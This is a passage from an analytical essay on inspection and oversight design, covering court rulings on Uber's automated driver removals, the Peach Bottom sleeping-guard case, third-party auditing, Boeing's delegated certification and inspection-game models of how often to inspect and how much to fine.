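Courts have dealt with this problem in disputes over decisions about people. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made by machines alone. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), EU guidelines say the human part in a decision can't be merely symbolic and has to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome.

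Four drivers went to court in Amsterdam after Uber permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software had flagged them using dozens of rules and that two employees had then made the final decision. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, adds that Uber's internal rules required those employees to consider other facts besides the software's findings. The lower court accepted this in 2021. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, the two employees had to agree on the decision, which the judge counted as human intervention.

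The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on April 4, 2023. It held that Uber hadn't shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as translated by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, notes that the court also considered that the review team worked in Kraków, Poland, and that the messages to drivers were very general. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, there were no examples or figures of the team talking to a driver before deciding whether to close his account permanently.

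The court reached this conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber had interviewed the fourth in person before closing his account, and the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened. The interview could give the reviewers information that the software didn't have. An operator who reads an independent gauge before turning the key does something similar, and an auditor can look for a record of that reading.

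Uber lost because it couldn't show what its reviewers had contributed, so the ruling doesn't establish that they approved everything. A more careful company with equally poor records might also have lost. An owner that claims its operators review the software's proposals should likewise have to produce evidence. Software can also influence a decision before it is formally made. Biber describes a case about Schufa, a German credit agency, in which an adviser to the EU's top court argued in March 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

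In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automating driver suspensions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice by the French regulator that worked on the case, says that Uber, with no human intervention, suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or removed them for low ratings. Uber says it will appeal, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. In the part of that report carried by Euronext, the stock exchange operator, the company denies ever automating permanent removals. It is easier for a regulator to prove that nobody took part in a decision than to prove that somebody took part without thinking.

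### Measuring whether approval is real

The Dutch regulator has proposed a stricter test than whether a reviewer is present. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the regulator's draft guidance of March 2025 would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when warranted. An auditor at a plant could use data to check whether reviewers overrule the algorithm when warranted.

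The obvious measure is the override rate, the share of the software's proposals that the operator rejects. A rate of zero over thousands of proposals is a reason to investigate, but the software may have been right every time. Setting a target for the rate would make it uninformative, since operators could meet the target by rejecting good proposals at random.

The owner can remove the ambiguity with planted errors, occasionally having the software propose something a competent operator should refuse, such as starting the chlorine pump when the independent gauge already shows a high level. An operator who checks properly and catches 90% of these errors would miss three in a row only once in a thousand times, while one who approves everything would always miss them. Planted signals that test attention work in a similar way, but they require the operator only to notice something, not to disagree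 with the software.

If the operator approves a planted error, an interlock that doesn't depend on the software has to keep the pump off so that the test doesn't cause the accident it simulates. The function that plants errors could also be used to show the operator false proposals, so the auditor has to include it in the architecture review and find out who can use it.

Planted errors test only whether the operator catches the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to plant. To supplement them, the owner could hide the software's proposal on a random sample of decisions, ask the operator what he would do and then reveal the proposal. If the operator's choices often differ from the software's proposals when those are hidden but never when they are visible, he is probably deferring to the software.

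Before any of this, an auditor can sometimes show by simple arithmetic that the operator can't be checking every proposal properly. If the software makes 200 proposals in an eight-hour shift and a proper check takes five minutes, checking them all would take nearly 17 hours. The owner then has to add people, reduce the number of proposals that need approval, or stop claiming that a person reviews each one.

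## When the inspected company does the inspecting

An owner that claims its operators really review the software's proposals will usually also collect the evidence for that claim. This is common in other kinds of inspection. Reactor owners write and mark their operators' tests and will soon run the mock attacks on their own guards, and vendors of truck logging devices certify their own products. In delegated inspection, a regulator leaves part of its checking to the company it regulates, or to someone that company pays.

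Regulators have good reasons to delegate inspections. The company has people on site, knows its own machinery and can open its records the same day, and the regulator saves money. Delegation differs from regulatory capture, in which an agency created to serve the public comes to serve the industry. Delegation is a policy that a regulator can announce, limit and reverse. An agency can drift into capture without any announcement, even if it does every inspection itself.

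One way to tell delegation from capture is to look at what the regulator does when the company's answer seems doubtful. A regulator that checks the answer, and takes the work back if necessary, has only delegated it. If the regulator keeps accepting doubtful answers, it is reasonable to suspect capture, though a shortage of inspectors can look the same from outside.

### Two accounts of capture

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule may be worth millions to a few companies but cost each member of the public very little, so the companies lobby harder. One of his examples was the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, which he linked partly to the railroads' interest in holding back a competitor.

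Stigler's theory explains who gets favourable rules better than it explains how an inspector behaves at a plant. Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite studied inspectors of Australian nursing homes in *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992). They distinguished between identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems of particular homes, and lacking toughness. They found that these attitudes were largely separate, so an inspector who sympathised with a manager could still be strict. They concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on an inspector's character.

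### The letter about Peach Bottom

In late March 2007 the resident inspectors at Peach Bottom received a letter from a former security manager at Wackenhut, which guarded the plant for its owner, Exelon. He wrote that exhausted guards were napping for 10 to 15 minutes or longer, depending on how often supervisors radioed them. He said the guards woke to answer and went back to sleep, and that some woke colleagues who would otherwise have missed a call. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General later reviewed how the agency handled the letter.

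The former manager also explained why ordinary checks would fail. Night inspections had found nothing, and guards, fearing retaliation, kept quiet when Exelon questioned them. He suggested putting cameras in the guard towers and in the "staging area", where guards waited between patrols. According to NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008), he also suggested watching the towers from the hillside behind the plant and sending NRC staff undercover to join the guards. He asked the NRC not to contact him or tell either company about the letter.

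An engineer at the NRC's regional office found three 2005 complaints about the plant's guards, including one about sleeping in the towers, none of which the NRC had confirmed. He also thought the letter contradicted itself, because it said that guards saw colleagues asleep in the towers but also that guards lay there out of sight. Nobody asked the former manager to explain. The former manager later said he would have given the NRC the names of guards who could confirm the sleeping.

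Under the NRC's directive on allegations, staff were to refer "as many allegations as possible to the licensee for action and response", except allegations against the owner's management. Two of the three concerns the regional office drew from the letter fell under that exception: that guards feared retaliation from Exelon's managers, and that those managers knew about the sleeping and weren't dealing with it properly. The office nevertheless sent all three to Exelon on April 30.

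It left out some of the most useful details, presumably to protect its source, so Exelon didn't learn that guards were waking one another for radio checks or that the staging area was a good place to look for sleeping guards. On the same day, four NRC security inspectors began a week-long routine inspection at the plant. Two of them knew about the letter, but only because one had attended a meeting about it, and nobody asked the team to look into its claims.

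Exelon's two investigators interviewed five managers and nine guards and checked records of working hours. They never visited the staging area, or ready room. On May 30 Exelon replied that it had not substantiated any of the concerns. It cited visits by supervisors and its radio checks, though the guards had allegedly learned to sleep between the checks. The NRC security inspector who read the reply doubted that the visits would catch anyone asleep in the towers. He phoned the plant to ask about the radio checks and was satisfied with the answer, and the NRC closed the file on August 22.

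### What a guard filmed

Nineteen days later, a reporter from the New York television station WCBS told the NRC that he had a video of inattentive guards at Peach Bottom. One of the guards had filmed his colleagues on four days between March and August. NRC (2008) identified ten inattentive guards, all from one of the plant's four security teams. They were in the ready room, which was locked, dimly lit and poorly ventilated. A file cabinet blocked its only window, so supervisors couldn't look in unannounced. In April a committee at the plant had refused to spend $150,000 on further renovations to the room.

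The guard had first raised the matter inside the plant. He showed his recordings to a maintenance technician in April and told a supervisor about them in June. Later that month, two supervisors told him to stop bringing video devices into the plant.

The former manager seems to have been right that guards were sleeping but wrong that overtime was the cause. None of the ten had exceeded the NRC's limits on those days, and none had worked more than 57 hours in a week, so Exelon's check of working hours could not have exposed them. The NRC's inspectors concluded that the lapses had not significantly weakened the plant's security, because guards in the ready room weren't keeping watch and had more than enough time to reach their positions.

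### Whether the referral was a mistake

The NRC's own review defended sending the concerns to Exelon on the grounds that an owner is responsible for its plant and can reach staff and records quickly. It said the regional office had respected the former manager's wish not to be contacted so that people like him would keep coming forward. The reviewers conceded that staff should have examined Exelon's answer about its managers more thoroughly, but doubted that more information would have changed the outcome. Regional staff made a similar argument to the inspector general, noting that the guards denied everything even when the NRC's own team interviewed them after the video.

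This argument leaves out the guard who was filming. By the end of April he had recorded five inattentive colleagues and shown the video to someone outside the security force. Exelon interviewed nobody from the team in the video, which was off duty during the interviews, so it missed the guards most likely to know about the inattentiveness. The guard who filmed them might not have told the company anyway, since in September he broke off an interview with Exelon and refused to answer questions without the NRC present. That is a good reason for the NRC to have done the interviews itself.

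The NRC's defence is stronger on inspections. When the resident inspectors began checking guards at night after the reporter's call, they found nobody inattentive. But by then the guards knew they were being checked, and inspectors can't easily surprise guards in a locked room.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General criticised the regional office for inconsistency. The regional office had judged that the letter raised no immediate safety issue, then treated the reporter's call as potentially significant on the day it came, although he gave almost no details. A claim to have a video deserves more urgency than an unsigned letter, but the letter's writer had proposed cameras, which could have produced the same evidence months earlier.

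This case does not look like regulatory capture as Stigler described it, because nothing suggests that anyone at the NRC gained by closing the file. One manager said that he didn't question an owner's integrity without a reason, and the security inspector said that the NRC lacked the resources to verify owners' answers routinely. Habitual trust and a limited budget both made delegation dangerous, because nobody independent checked the result.

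### A small fine and a revised directive

NRC (2009) proposed a fine of $65,000 that January, about 5% of the fine for the sleeping operators at the same plant in 1988. The agency gave Exelon credit for prompt and comprehensive corrections, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC responds to plant security violations*. Exelon had replaced Wackenhut's guards with its own at all ten of its nuclear plants. Stockton, in *Peter Stockton's Comments to NRC's Regulatory Information Conference Seminar*, called the fine "no deterrent at all". Speaking for the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, he calculated that the penalty could have reached $23 million.

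POGO also wanted the NRC to refer as few allegations as possible. The NRC chose a middle course, and NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2010) tells staff to request information from owners about "selected allegations, if appropriate". NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024) moves partway back toward referral, saying staff should request information "whenever possible and appropriate".

Other changes matter more than this wording. The NRC must now tell resident inspectors about open allegations at their plant, and visiting inspectors about those that concern the areas they will inspect. If an allegation of wrongdoing is too vague to pursue, staff should normally try to get more detail from the person who made it before they ask the owner. In 2007 that rule would have directed the NRC to the former manager and his list of names, though the agency would still have had to decide whether to override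 his request not to be contacted.

### An experiment with polluting factories

A regulator can also require companies to hire outside auditors instead of inspecting themselves. Many factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to do this since 1996. The auditors measure air and water pollution three times a year and send the state's pollution control board an annual report. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing a customer.

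Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly chose 233 of 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, for the new arrangement and left the other 240 as they were. The researchers assigned an auditor to each of the 233 factories at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent agencies repeated the pollution measurements for a random 20% of the audits. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

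These repeat measurements, called back-checks, used the same technology and procedures as the audits, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, so the researchers could measure how inaccurate the auditors' reports were. Under the old arrangement, auditors typically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% exceeded it in the back-checks.

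Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance. The factories they audited then cut their pollution, mostly water pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations, according to J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India*. This is a modest reduction, which would move a factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile if factories' pollution followed a bell curve.

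Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison between factories that chose different auditors. The main limitation is that the researchers changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The bonus began only in the second year, so comparing the two years gives a hint about its effect, but by then auditors may also have learned that the back-checks were real.

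A court judgment created the old arrangement, and industry representatives asked the court to reconsider the judgment, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. In 2015 the pollution board issued new guidelines that require auditors to be assigned at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### Boeing's employees as the regulator's inspectors

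For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let employees of aircraft makers approve parts of their employer's designs on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed its own in a unit that grew to about 1,500 people, while an FAA office of about 45 oversaw the unit.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, and two of its pilots concealed this from the FAA officials who decided what training airline pilots needed. The manuals therefore didn't explain MCAS. After false sensor readings set it off, 737 MAXs crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 Boeing admitted the deception and agreed to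 pay more than $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million fine, to settle a criminal charge.

Delegation, which is often blamed for the crashes, was one of several problems. It left much of the safety assessment of MCAS to Boeing. The final report of the House transportation committee's majority staff (September 2020) also describes a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they perceived undue pressure. In a separate dispute over protecting the rudder cables from engine debris, FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists, which looks more like regulatory capture. The concealment of the change to MCAS was deceit, which might have fooled even an FAA that did all the work itself.

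In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on the agency's behalf and to assign its own safety advisers to them. Managers who interfere with these individuals' work now face penalties. The FAA had already stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. A month later, experts whom Congress had ordered the FAA to convene found that Boeing's reorganised unit still left room for retaliation, for example through decisions about pay. In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing issue certificates for some aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. If the FAA records how many defects each side finds, it can compare the two instead of judging Boeing's inspections largely by Boeing's own reports.

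### Choosing, paying and checking the inspector

Random assignment and payment from a common pool should carry over most easily to other industries. A regulator could randomly pick a control-software auditor from an approved list and charge the owner a fixed fee. The embedded evaluators promised at AI companies raise the same issue, since a company that picks and pays its evaluators can also drop them. The list has to be long enough for random assignment to matter. If only three firms can audit a reactor's software, each will expect to audit the same owner again, and may hope to sell it other services in the meantime.

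Even rare back-checks give auditors a strong reason to be honest. If one audit in five is back-checked and an auditor falsifies ten reports, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them will be checked. The method works best for conditions that persist. A factory that pollutes in March probably still pollutes in April, so a second team can measure it again. But a guard's nap will have ended before the second team arrives, so the back-checker would need a recording that the owner couldn't edit.

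The evidence for rotating inspectors comes mostly from accounting. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) studied Chinese rules that force the partner in charge of a company's audit to change after some years. Auditors corrected the company's accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. This suggests that new reviewers find problems the old ones missed, and that people are more careful when they expect a new reviewer. The NRC has moved in the opposite direction by letting resident inspectors stay longer at one plant.

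Whistleblowers can report what no auditor sees, but Kerry Beal, the guard at Peach Bottom, lost his job after doing so. Exelon did not keep him when it took over the guard force because he "did not meet the selection criteria", according to a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Peach Bottom whistle-blower fired* (2007). Beal blamed poor reports in his file, which he said his supervisors had written in retaliation, and said that the NRC had investigated him for filming, according to POGO's *Whistleblower Demands NRC Commission Conducts Investigation of Security Violations*. Whether or not his account is right, other guards could see that he no longer worked there.

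American law lets nuclear workers who suffer retaliation complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days. The NRC first offers them mediation with the employer, and if the two sides settle on acceptable terms, it neither investigates nor penalises the retaliation. A settlement may be the best result for the worker, but it does little to reassure colleagues, who may never learn that the company had to pay.

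Rewards more directly offset what whistleblowers lose by reporting. Under a US law on pollution from ships, a court can give up to half the fine to the person whose information led to the conviction, often a crew member who photographed an illegal pipe. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where they could often claim a share of the money the government recovered, and 14% elsewhere. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the gap probably overstates the effect of rewards.

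A share of the fine is worth having only if the fine is large. Half of the Peach Bottom fine would have been $32,500, probably less than a year's pay for a guard who expected to lose his job.

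## How often to inspect and how much to fine

A larger fine would give a guard more reason to report a violation and should make the owner less willing to commit one. How much it deters the owner depends on how often inspectors come and what they notice. Mathematicians study this with the inspection game, a model that grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s. A regulator can use it to calculate how often to inspect. The model's best-known result is that heavier fines may not reduce violations.

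### What the owner has to gain

Suppose an owner saves *g* dollars by leaving one shift short of its minimum crew. An inspector visits any given shift with probability *p* and, on a visit, detects the violation with probability *d*, so the detection probability for that shift is *pd*. The inspector may miss the violation because an absent operator could plausibly be elsewhere on the site. An owner who is caught has to call in the missing operator, which eliminates the saving, and pay a fine *F*.

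An owner who cares only about money gains *g* with probability 1 − *pd* and loses *F* with probability *pd*. The owner has nothing to gain on average when the two balance:

(1 − *pd*) × *g* = *pd* × *F*, which gives *pd* = *g*/(*g* + *F*)

If the saving is $2,000 and the fine is $145,000, the amount the NRC proposed for the false rounds at Vogtle, the detection probability has to be 2,000/147,000, or about 1.4%. If a visit exposes the violation half the time, the inspector must visit about 2.7% of shifts. At a plant with two 12-hour shifts a day, that is 20 of the year's 730 shifts.

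We get the same answer by imagining an owner who leaves every shift short. At that inspection rate, the owner gets away with it 72.5 times on average before an inspector finds out, which saves $145,000, the same amount as the fine.

*d* and *p* have the same effect in the formula, so a violation that is hard to see requires many more visits. For example, an inspector might recognise only one time in 20 that an operator is signing whatever the software proposes, and would then have to visit 27% of shifts with the same saving and fine. It may be cheaper to make the violation easier to see, for example by planting errors in the software's proposals, than to make ten times as many visits.

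In some versions of the game, the offender keeps the gain even when caught. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), for example, the required detection probability is the gain divided by the penalty. Using that formula here raises the inspection rate from 2.7% to 2.8%, so the choice of version hardly matters when the fine is much larger than the gain.

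### Why a tenfold fine can change nothing

So far the inspection rate has been fixed, but an inspector also has a budget and other work to do. Suppose a visit costs *c* and catching a violation is worth *v* to the regulator. If a fraction *q* of shifts are short-staffed, a visit is worth *qdv* on average, so the inspector has reason to come only if *qdv* is greater than *c*.

Now neither side can settle on a fixed plan. If the inspector always comes, the owner complies. If the owner always complies, the inspector stays away, and then the owner starts leaving shifts short again. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably, at rates that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing. The inspector visits 2.7% of shifts, as before, and the owner violates at the rate where a visit just pays for itself:

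*q* = *c*/(*dv*)

If a visit costs $1,000 and catching a violation is worth $50,000, the owner understaffs 4% of shifts, regardless of the size of the fine.

| Change | Shifts inspected | Shifts left short |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 4% |
| Fine ten times larger | 0.28% | 4% |
| Visits cost half as much | 2.7% | 2% |
| Every visit exposes the violation | 1.4% | 2% |

With a fine of $1.45 million, the inspector needs to visit only about two shifts a year to keep the owner indifferent between complying and violating. This saves the regulator money but does not change the owner's behavior.

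*The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis 1989) makes this point about speeding drivers. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat rain as a probability, because the weather doesn't react to the decision. A driver who treats the police the same way commits what Tsebelis called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone. Tsebelis accepts that heavier fines will probably reduce speeding in the short run, but the police then notice and relax, and speeding returns to its old level. The same happens if the government rewards compliance instead. If it paid half the cost of the full crew, the owner would still leave 4% of shifts short, and the inspector would come half as often.

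The usual objection is that nobody calculates like this. *Finite Population Dynamics* notes that the standard solution assumes perfectly rational players who deliberately randomise. Tsebelis answered that the same rates emerge if drivers and police switch to whatever has been working better. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, wrote that Tsebelis's case for game theory over decision theory had withstood the commentaries on it.

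A more serious weakness is the assumption that inspectors cut back as soon as violations fall. Resident inspectors at a nuclear plant are on site anyway. If they always check 1% of shifts, the detection probability can't drop below 0.5%, and in this example any fine above $398,000 deters the owner completely. The paradox holds only while the regulator can reduce its visits. But regulators do reduce them, as the NRC did in 2026, partly because it was making fewer serious findings.

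### Publishing the rate

An inspector can escape the paradox by choosing an inspection rate in advance, announcing it and sticking to it. The mathematician Michael Maschler worked this out in the 1960s, and the idea is now called inspector leadership. In their survey *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) argue that it applies naturally to inspections because an inspector can openly declare a strategy, while an owner can hardly announce a plan to break the law.

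Suppose the regulator announces that it will visit 3% of shifts, chosen at random. The detection probability is 1.5%, so an owner would lose about $205 on average by leaving a shift short, and therefore complies. Visits cost the regulator an average of $30 a shift. Without the commitment, the violation rate is 4%, which costs an average of $2,000 a shift if each uncaught violation does $50,000 of harm.

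The size of the fine also matters again. With a fine ten times as large, the regulator could announce an inspection rate of 0.3% and still get full compliance. Heavier fines then reduce the cost of inspection without reducing compliance, as most people would expect.

A promised inspection rate is difficult to keep because once every owner complies, inspectors find nothing and each $1,000 visit looks like a waste. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2016) notes that an inspector who cannot commit to a rate would not inspect a law-abiding owner. A regulator that publishes a rate therefore needs something to hold it to that rate, such as a law, a treaty or an outside auditor.

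Maschler imagined a roulette wheel that decides whether the inspector comes, with odds anyone can check. A modern version could use a hash, the file fingerprint that auditors use to compare software. At the start of the year, a program gives each shift a 3% chance of a visit. The regulator publishes the hash of the resulting list but keeps the list secret, so owners know the rate but not the dates. In December the regulator publishes the list, and anyone can check that it matches the hash and that inspectors made the listed visits.

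### When the visits run out

Regulators usually have a fixed number of inspections rather than a fixed probability of inspecting. In the RAND Corporation study *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) asked how to spread a limited number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as seismic tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. According to von Stengel, the other side in Dresher's game can count the inspections.

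If an inspector can make one visit over three shifts, and an owner gains as much from getting away with a violation as they would lose by being caught, the inspector's best plan is as follows.

| Shift | Chance of a visit, if the inspector hasn't come yet | Chance of a visit, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| Second | 1 in 3 | 1 in 4 |
| Third | Certain | 1 in 2 |

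The inspector waits until the last shift half the time, because an early visit leaves the remaining shifts uninspected. Even so, the owner can wait until after the visit and then break the rules without being caught. Announcing the plan only partly helps. Von Stengel proves that an owner facing an announced plan obeys the rules while visits remain and breaks them once there are none.

The simplest remedy is to have no quota. If each shift has the same 3% chance of a visit regardless of what happened before, the owner can't use a visit on Monday to predict whether one will come on Tuesday. The regulator's workload would be uneven, averaging 22 visits a year but falling outside the range of 13 to 31 in about one year in 20. A stated minimum, like the NRC's 50 hours of off-hours inspection at each site, does little harm if inspectors sometimes go well beyond it. If they always stop at 50, a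 crew can count the hours and work out when the inspections are over.

Von Stengel also considers an owner who can commit several violations of different value, such as successive thefts of nuclear material where the last one completes a bomb. Inspectors don't know what they missed on the days they stayed away, but he shows that their best plan doesn't depend on it if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the owner would have gained from it. This is a good reason to scale fines to the gain.

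### How many entries to check

Inspections can deter violations without finding many. An inspector who wants to know whether a log contains false entries has a different problem, which is how many to check. If a fraction *f* of the entries are false and the inspector checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

because (1 − *f*) is the chance that a single entry is honest, and the inspector finds nothing only if all *n* are.

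| Share of entries that are false | Checks needed for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |
| 0.1% | about 2,300 |

The number of checks needed depends little on the length of the log unless the log is short. If 5% of entries are false, 41 checks are enough for a log of 200 entries, and 45 are enough for a log of a million. Inspectors who check "10% of the records" therefore check too many entries in long logs and too few in short ones.

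An inspector who checks 45 entries and finds none false can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6.4% of all entries are false. When 5% of entries are false, 45 checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one. If each check catches a false entry only half the time, because some doors have no readers, the same chance takes 91 checks.

The formula also assumes that false entries are scattered evenly, but they usually aren't, since one operator may write all of them. If the inspector takes 45 entries from a week when that operator was on holiday, the chance of finding a false one is zero. The inspector therefore has to spread the sample over operators, shifts and months. An inspector who suspects that some operators falsify everything and others nothing should check a few entries from every operator instead of many entries from a few operators.

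The formula also shows why inspectors may find very few violations even when they visit often enough to deter them. Suppose an owner leaves 5% of shifts short even though it doesn't pay. An inspector who makes 22 random visits a year and notices the gap half the time has a 43% chance of finding at least one short shift. A year without findings is therefore poor evidence that the crew was always complete.

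### Honest owners and false alarms

Inspectors sometimes accuse owners who have done nothing wrong, for example because a door reader fails or a licence check uses an old list. Suppose 5% of visits to a fully staffed shift end in a mistaken fine. Owners who comply then risk fines too, so cheating adds less to an owner's expected fines, and the inspector has to visit 3.0% of shifts instead of 2.7% to deter the same owner.

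This changes little for the inspector but badly hurts the honest owner, who now receives 22 visits and about 1.1 undeserved fines a year, at a cost of about $160,000. If half of the visits to honest owners ended in a fine, the fines would deter almost nobody, because owners would be fined equally often whether or not they obeyed.

The chapter *Inspector Leadership*, in a Cambridge University Press book on verification, observes that both sides want to avoid false alarms and that the inspected party obeys the rules in the vast majority of cases. Most alarms may therefore be false, as with mismatched door records. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) study inspections that continue over time and may produce false alarms. They assume that the inspector announces the procedure in advance and that the procedure appears plausible. Under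 reasonable assumptions, the other side then complies.

A regulator can treat the first alarm as a reason to check again. If a second check clears nine in ten of the honest owners and very few of the dishonest ones, undeserved fines at the plant above fall to about one every nine years. The second check adds little work, because the inspector does it only after an alarm.

### How large a fine can be

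If the regulator can commit to an inspection rate, a huge fine and a few visits would seem to be the cheapest way to get compliance, but this approach has two drawbacks. A false alarm could ruin an honest company with an undeserved fine of $1.45 million. Some owners also can't pay, so a trucking company that has only $100,000 loses the same amount whether the fine is $145,000 or $1.45 million. Inspectors would have to visit such a company more often than a rich one, but they would do the opposite if they concentrated on the largest facilities.

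A maximum fine for everything also removes the incentive to stop at a small violation. If the fine for leaving one shift short is the same as for leaving the control room empty all year, an owner who has done the first faces no larger fine for doing the second. As with false logs, heavy fines also discourage owners from looking for violations themselves.

The formula depends on the fine the owner expects to pay, and most of the NRC's more serious enforcement actions are notices without a fine. If an owner expected the NRC to impose the $145,000 fine in only 21% of cases, roughly in line with its record for 2025, the expected fine would be about $30,000, and the inspector would have to visit 12% of shifts, or 90 a year. This overstates the problem, because a notice brings extra scrutiny and embarrassment, and many of the notices go to owners who reported themselves. But it suggests that a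 modest fine imposed every time could deter more than a large one imposed rarely.

A fine on the company may also fail to deter the person who makes the decision. A shift supervisor who leaves a post empty to stay within budget gets credit for the saving, while the fine comes out of someone else's budget two years later. Unless the company passes some of the cost on to the supervisor, the supervisor's own *F* is close to zero.

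Withdrawing a licence is the heaviest sanction, and its force doesn't depend on how much money the company has. But the regulator may not dare to use it, because closing a town's only waterworks, for example, would hurt the town more than the owner. If an owner believes there is a 1 in 100 chance that the regulator would close a plant worth $500 million, the expected loss is $5 million, and perhaps nothing once the regulator has backed down in public. A short suspension is a more believable threat. Ports can detain a ship for a few days over a faulty fire door, and they do so hundreds of times a year because the ship can leave as soon as the owner repairs the door.

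The game simplifies how owners behave. Many would staff their shifts properly without any inspection, out of conscience or fear of an accident, and others badly misjudge their chances of being caught. The formulas are more useful for showing which changes matter, such as a better *d* or a promise the regulator can't break, than for producing a number like 2.7% that a regulator should adopt.

### What randomly chosen inspections did

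It is hard to find out whether inspections work because inspectors tend to visit workplaces where something has gone wrong. Inspected workplaces therefore have more accidents than others, and their records may later improve even without an inspection. According to a 2014 summary by AISP, a programme at the University of Pennsylvania, ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate.

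California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections at random, which allows a fair comparison between workplaces that were inspected and those that were not. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

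The study is strong evidence that a visit makes a workplace safer. It is weaker evidence about the inspection game, because both groups faced the same chance of a visit beforehand. If the threat of inspection was already keeping everybody careful, the comparison would miss that effect, and the true benefit of the programme would be larger than 9%. The study also doesn't show whether managers feared another fine or simply learned from the inspector that a machine lacked a guard. The answer would affect whether a regulator spends money on more random visits, to strengthen the threat, or on longer ones, to teach managers more. To measure the effect of the threat, a regulator would have to tell randomly chosen owners that their chance of a visit had gone up, then compare them with the rest before anybody visits.

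### Pollution on the other five days

The evidence on predictable inspections is better. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many air monitoring stations measure soot and dust only one day in six, and it publishes the schedule before the year begins. According to the EPA, daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per station, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to check the other five days. At about 10:30 each morning, a NASA satellite measures how much sunlight small airborne particles block in squares 10 km across. The paper compared monitored with unmonitored days around 1,193 stations in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Nothing else in nature or the economy follows a six-day cycle, so any difference between the days is almost certainly a response to the monitoring schedule.

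Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual legal limit, and there was no gap when the air had been clean. There was also no gap around stations that measured every day. Where the EPA retired a station that measured one day in six, the gap closed because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored. The official readings had therefore been too low, and the higher pollution on unmonitored days was the normal level.

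Factories couldn't easily have done this alone, since they rarely know last month's readings and the penalties fall on whole counties. Zou examined 6,232 public warnings in which local governments asked people to drive less and save energy because the air was bad, and found that governments were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. So some of the officials responsible for clean air seem to have helped produce the misleadingly low readings.

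At stations that measured one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant. Zou suggests that doubling the frequency might remove much of the gaming, though he still found signs of it at some of these stations. Choosing the days at random would address the gaming more directly, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle because a random one is harder to run.

Owners can also switch the monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors for shutdowns that looked strategic and found clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. An inspector at a plant should therefore check when door readers and cameras were out of order, as well as what they recorded.

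### Nursing homes that could guess the date

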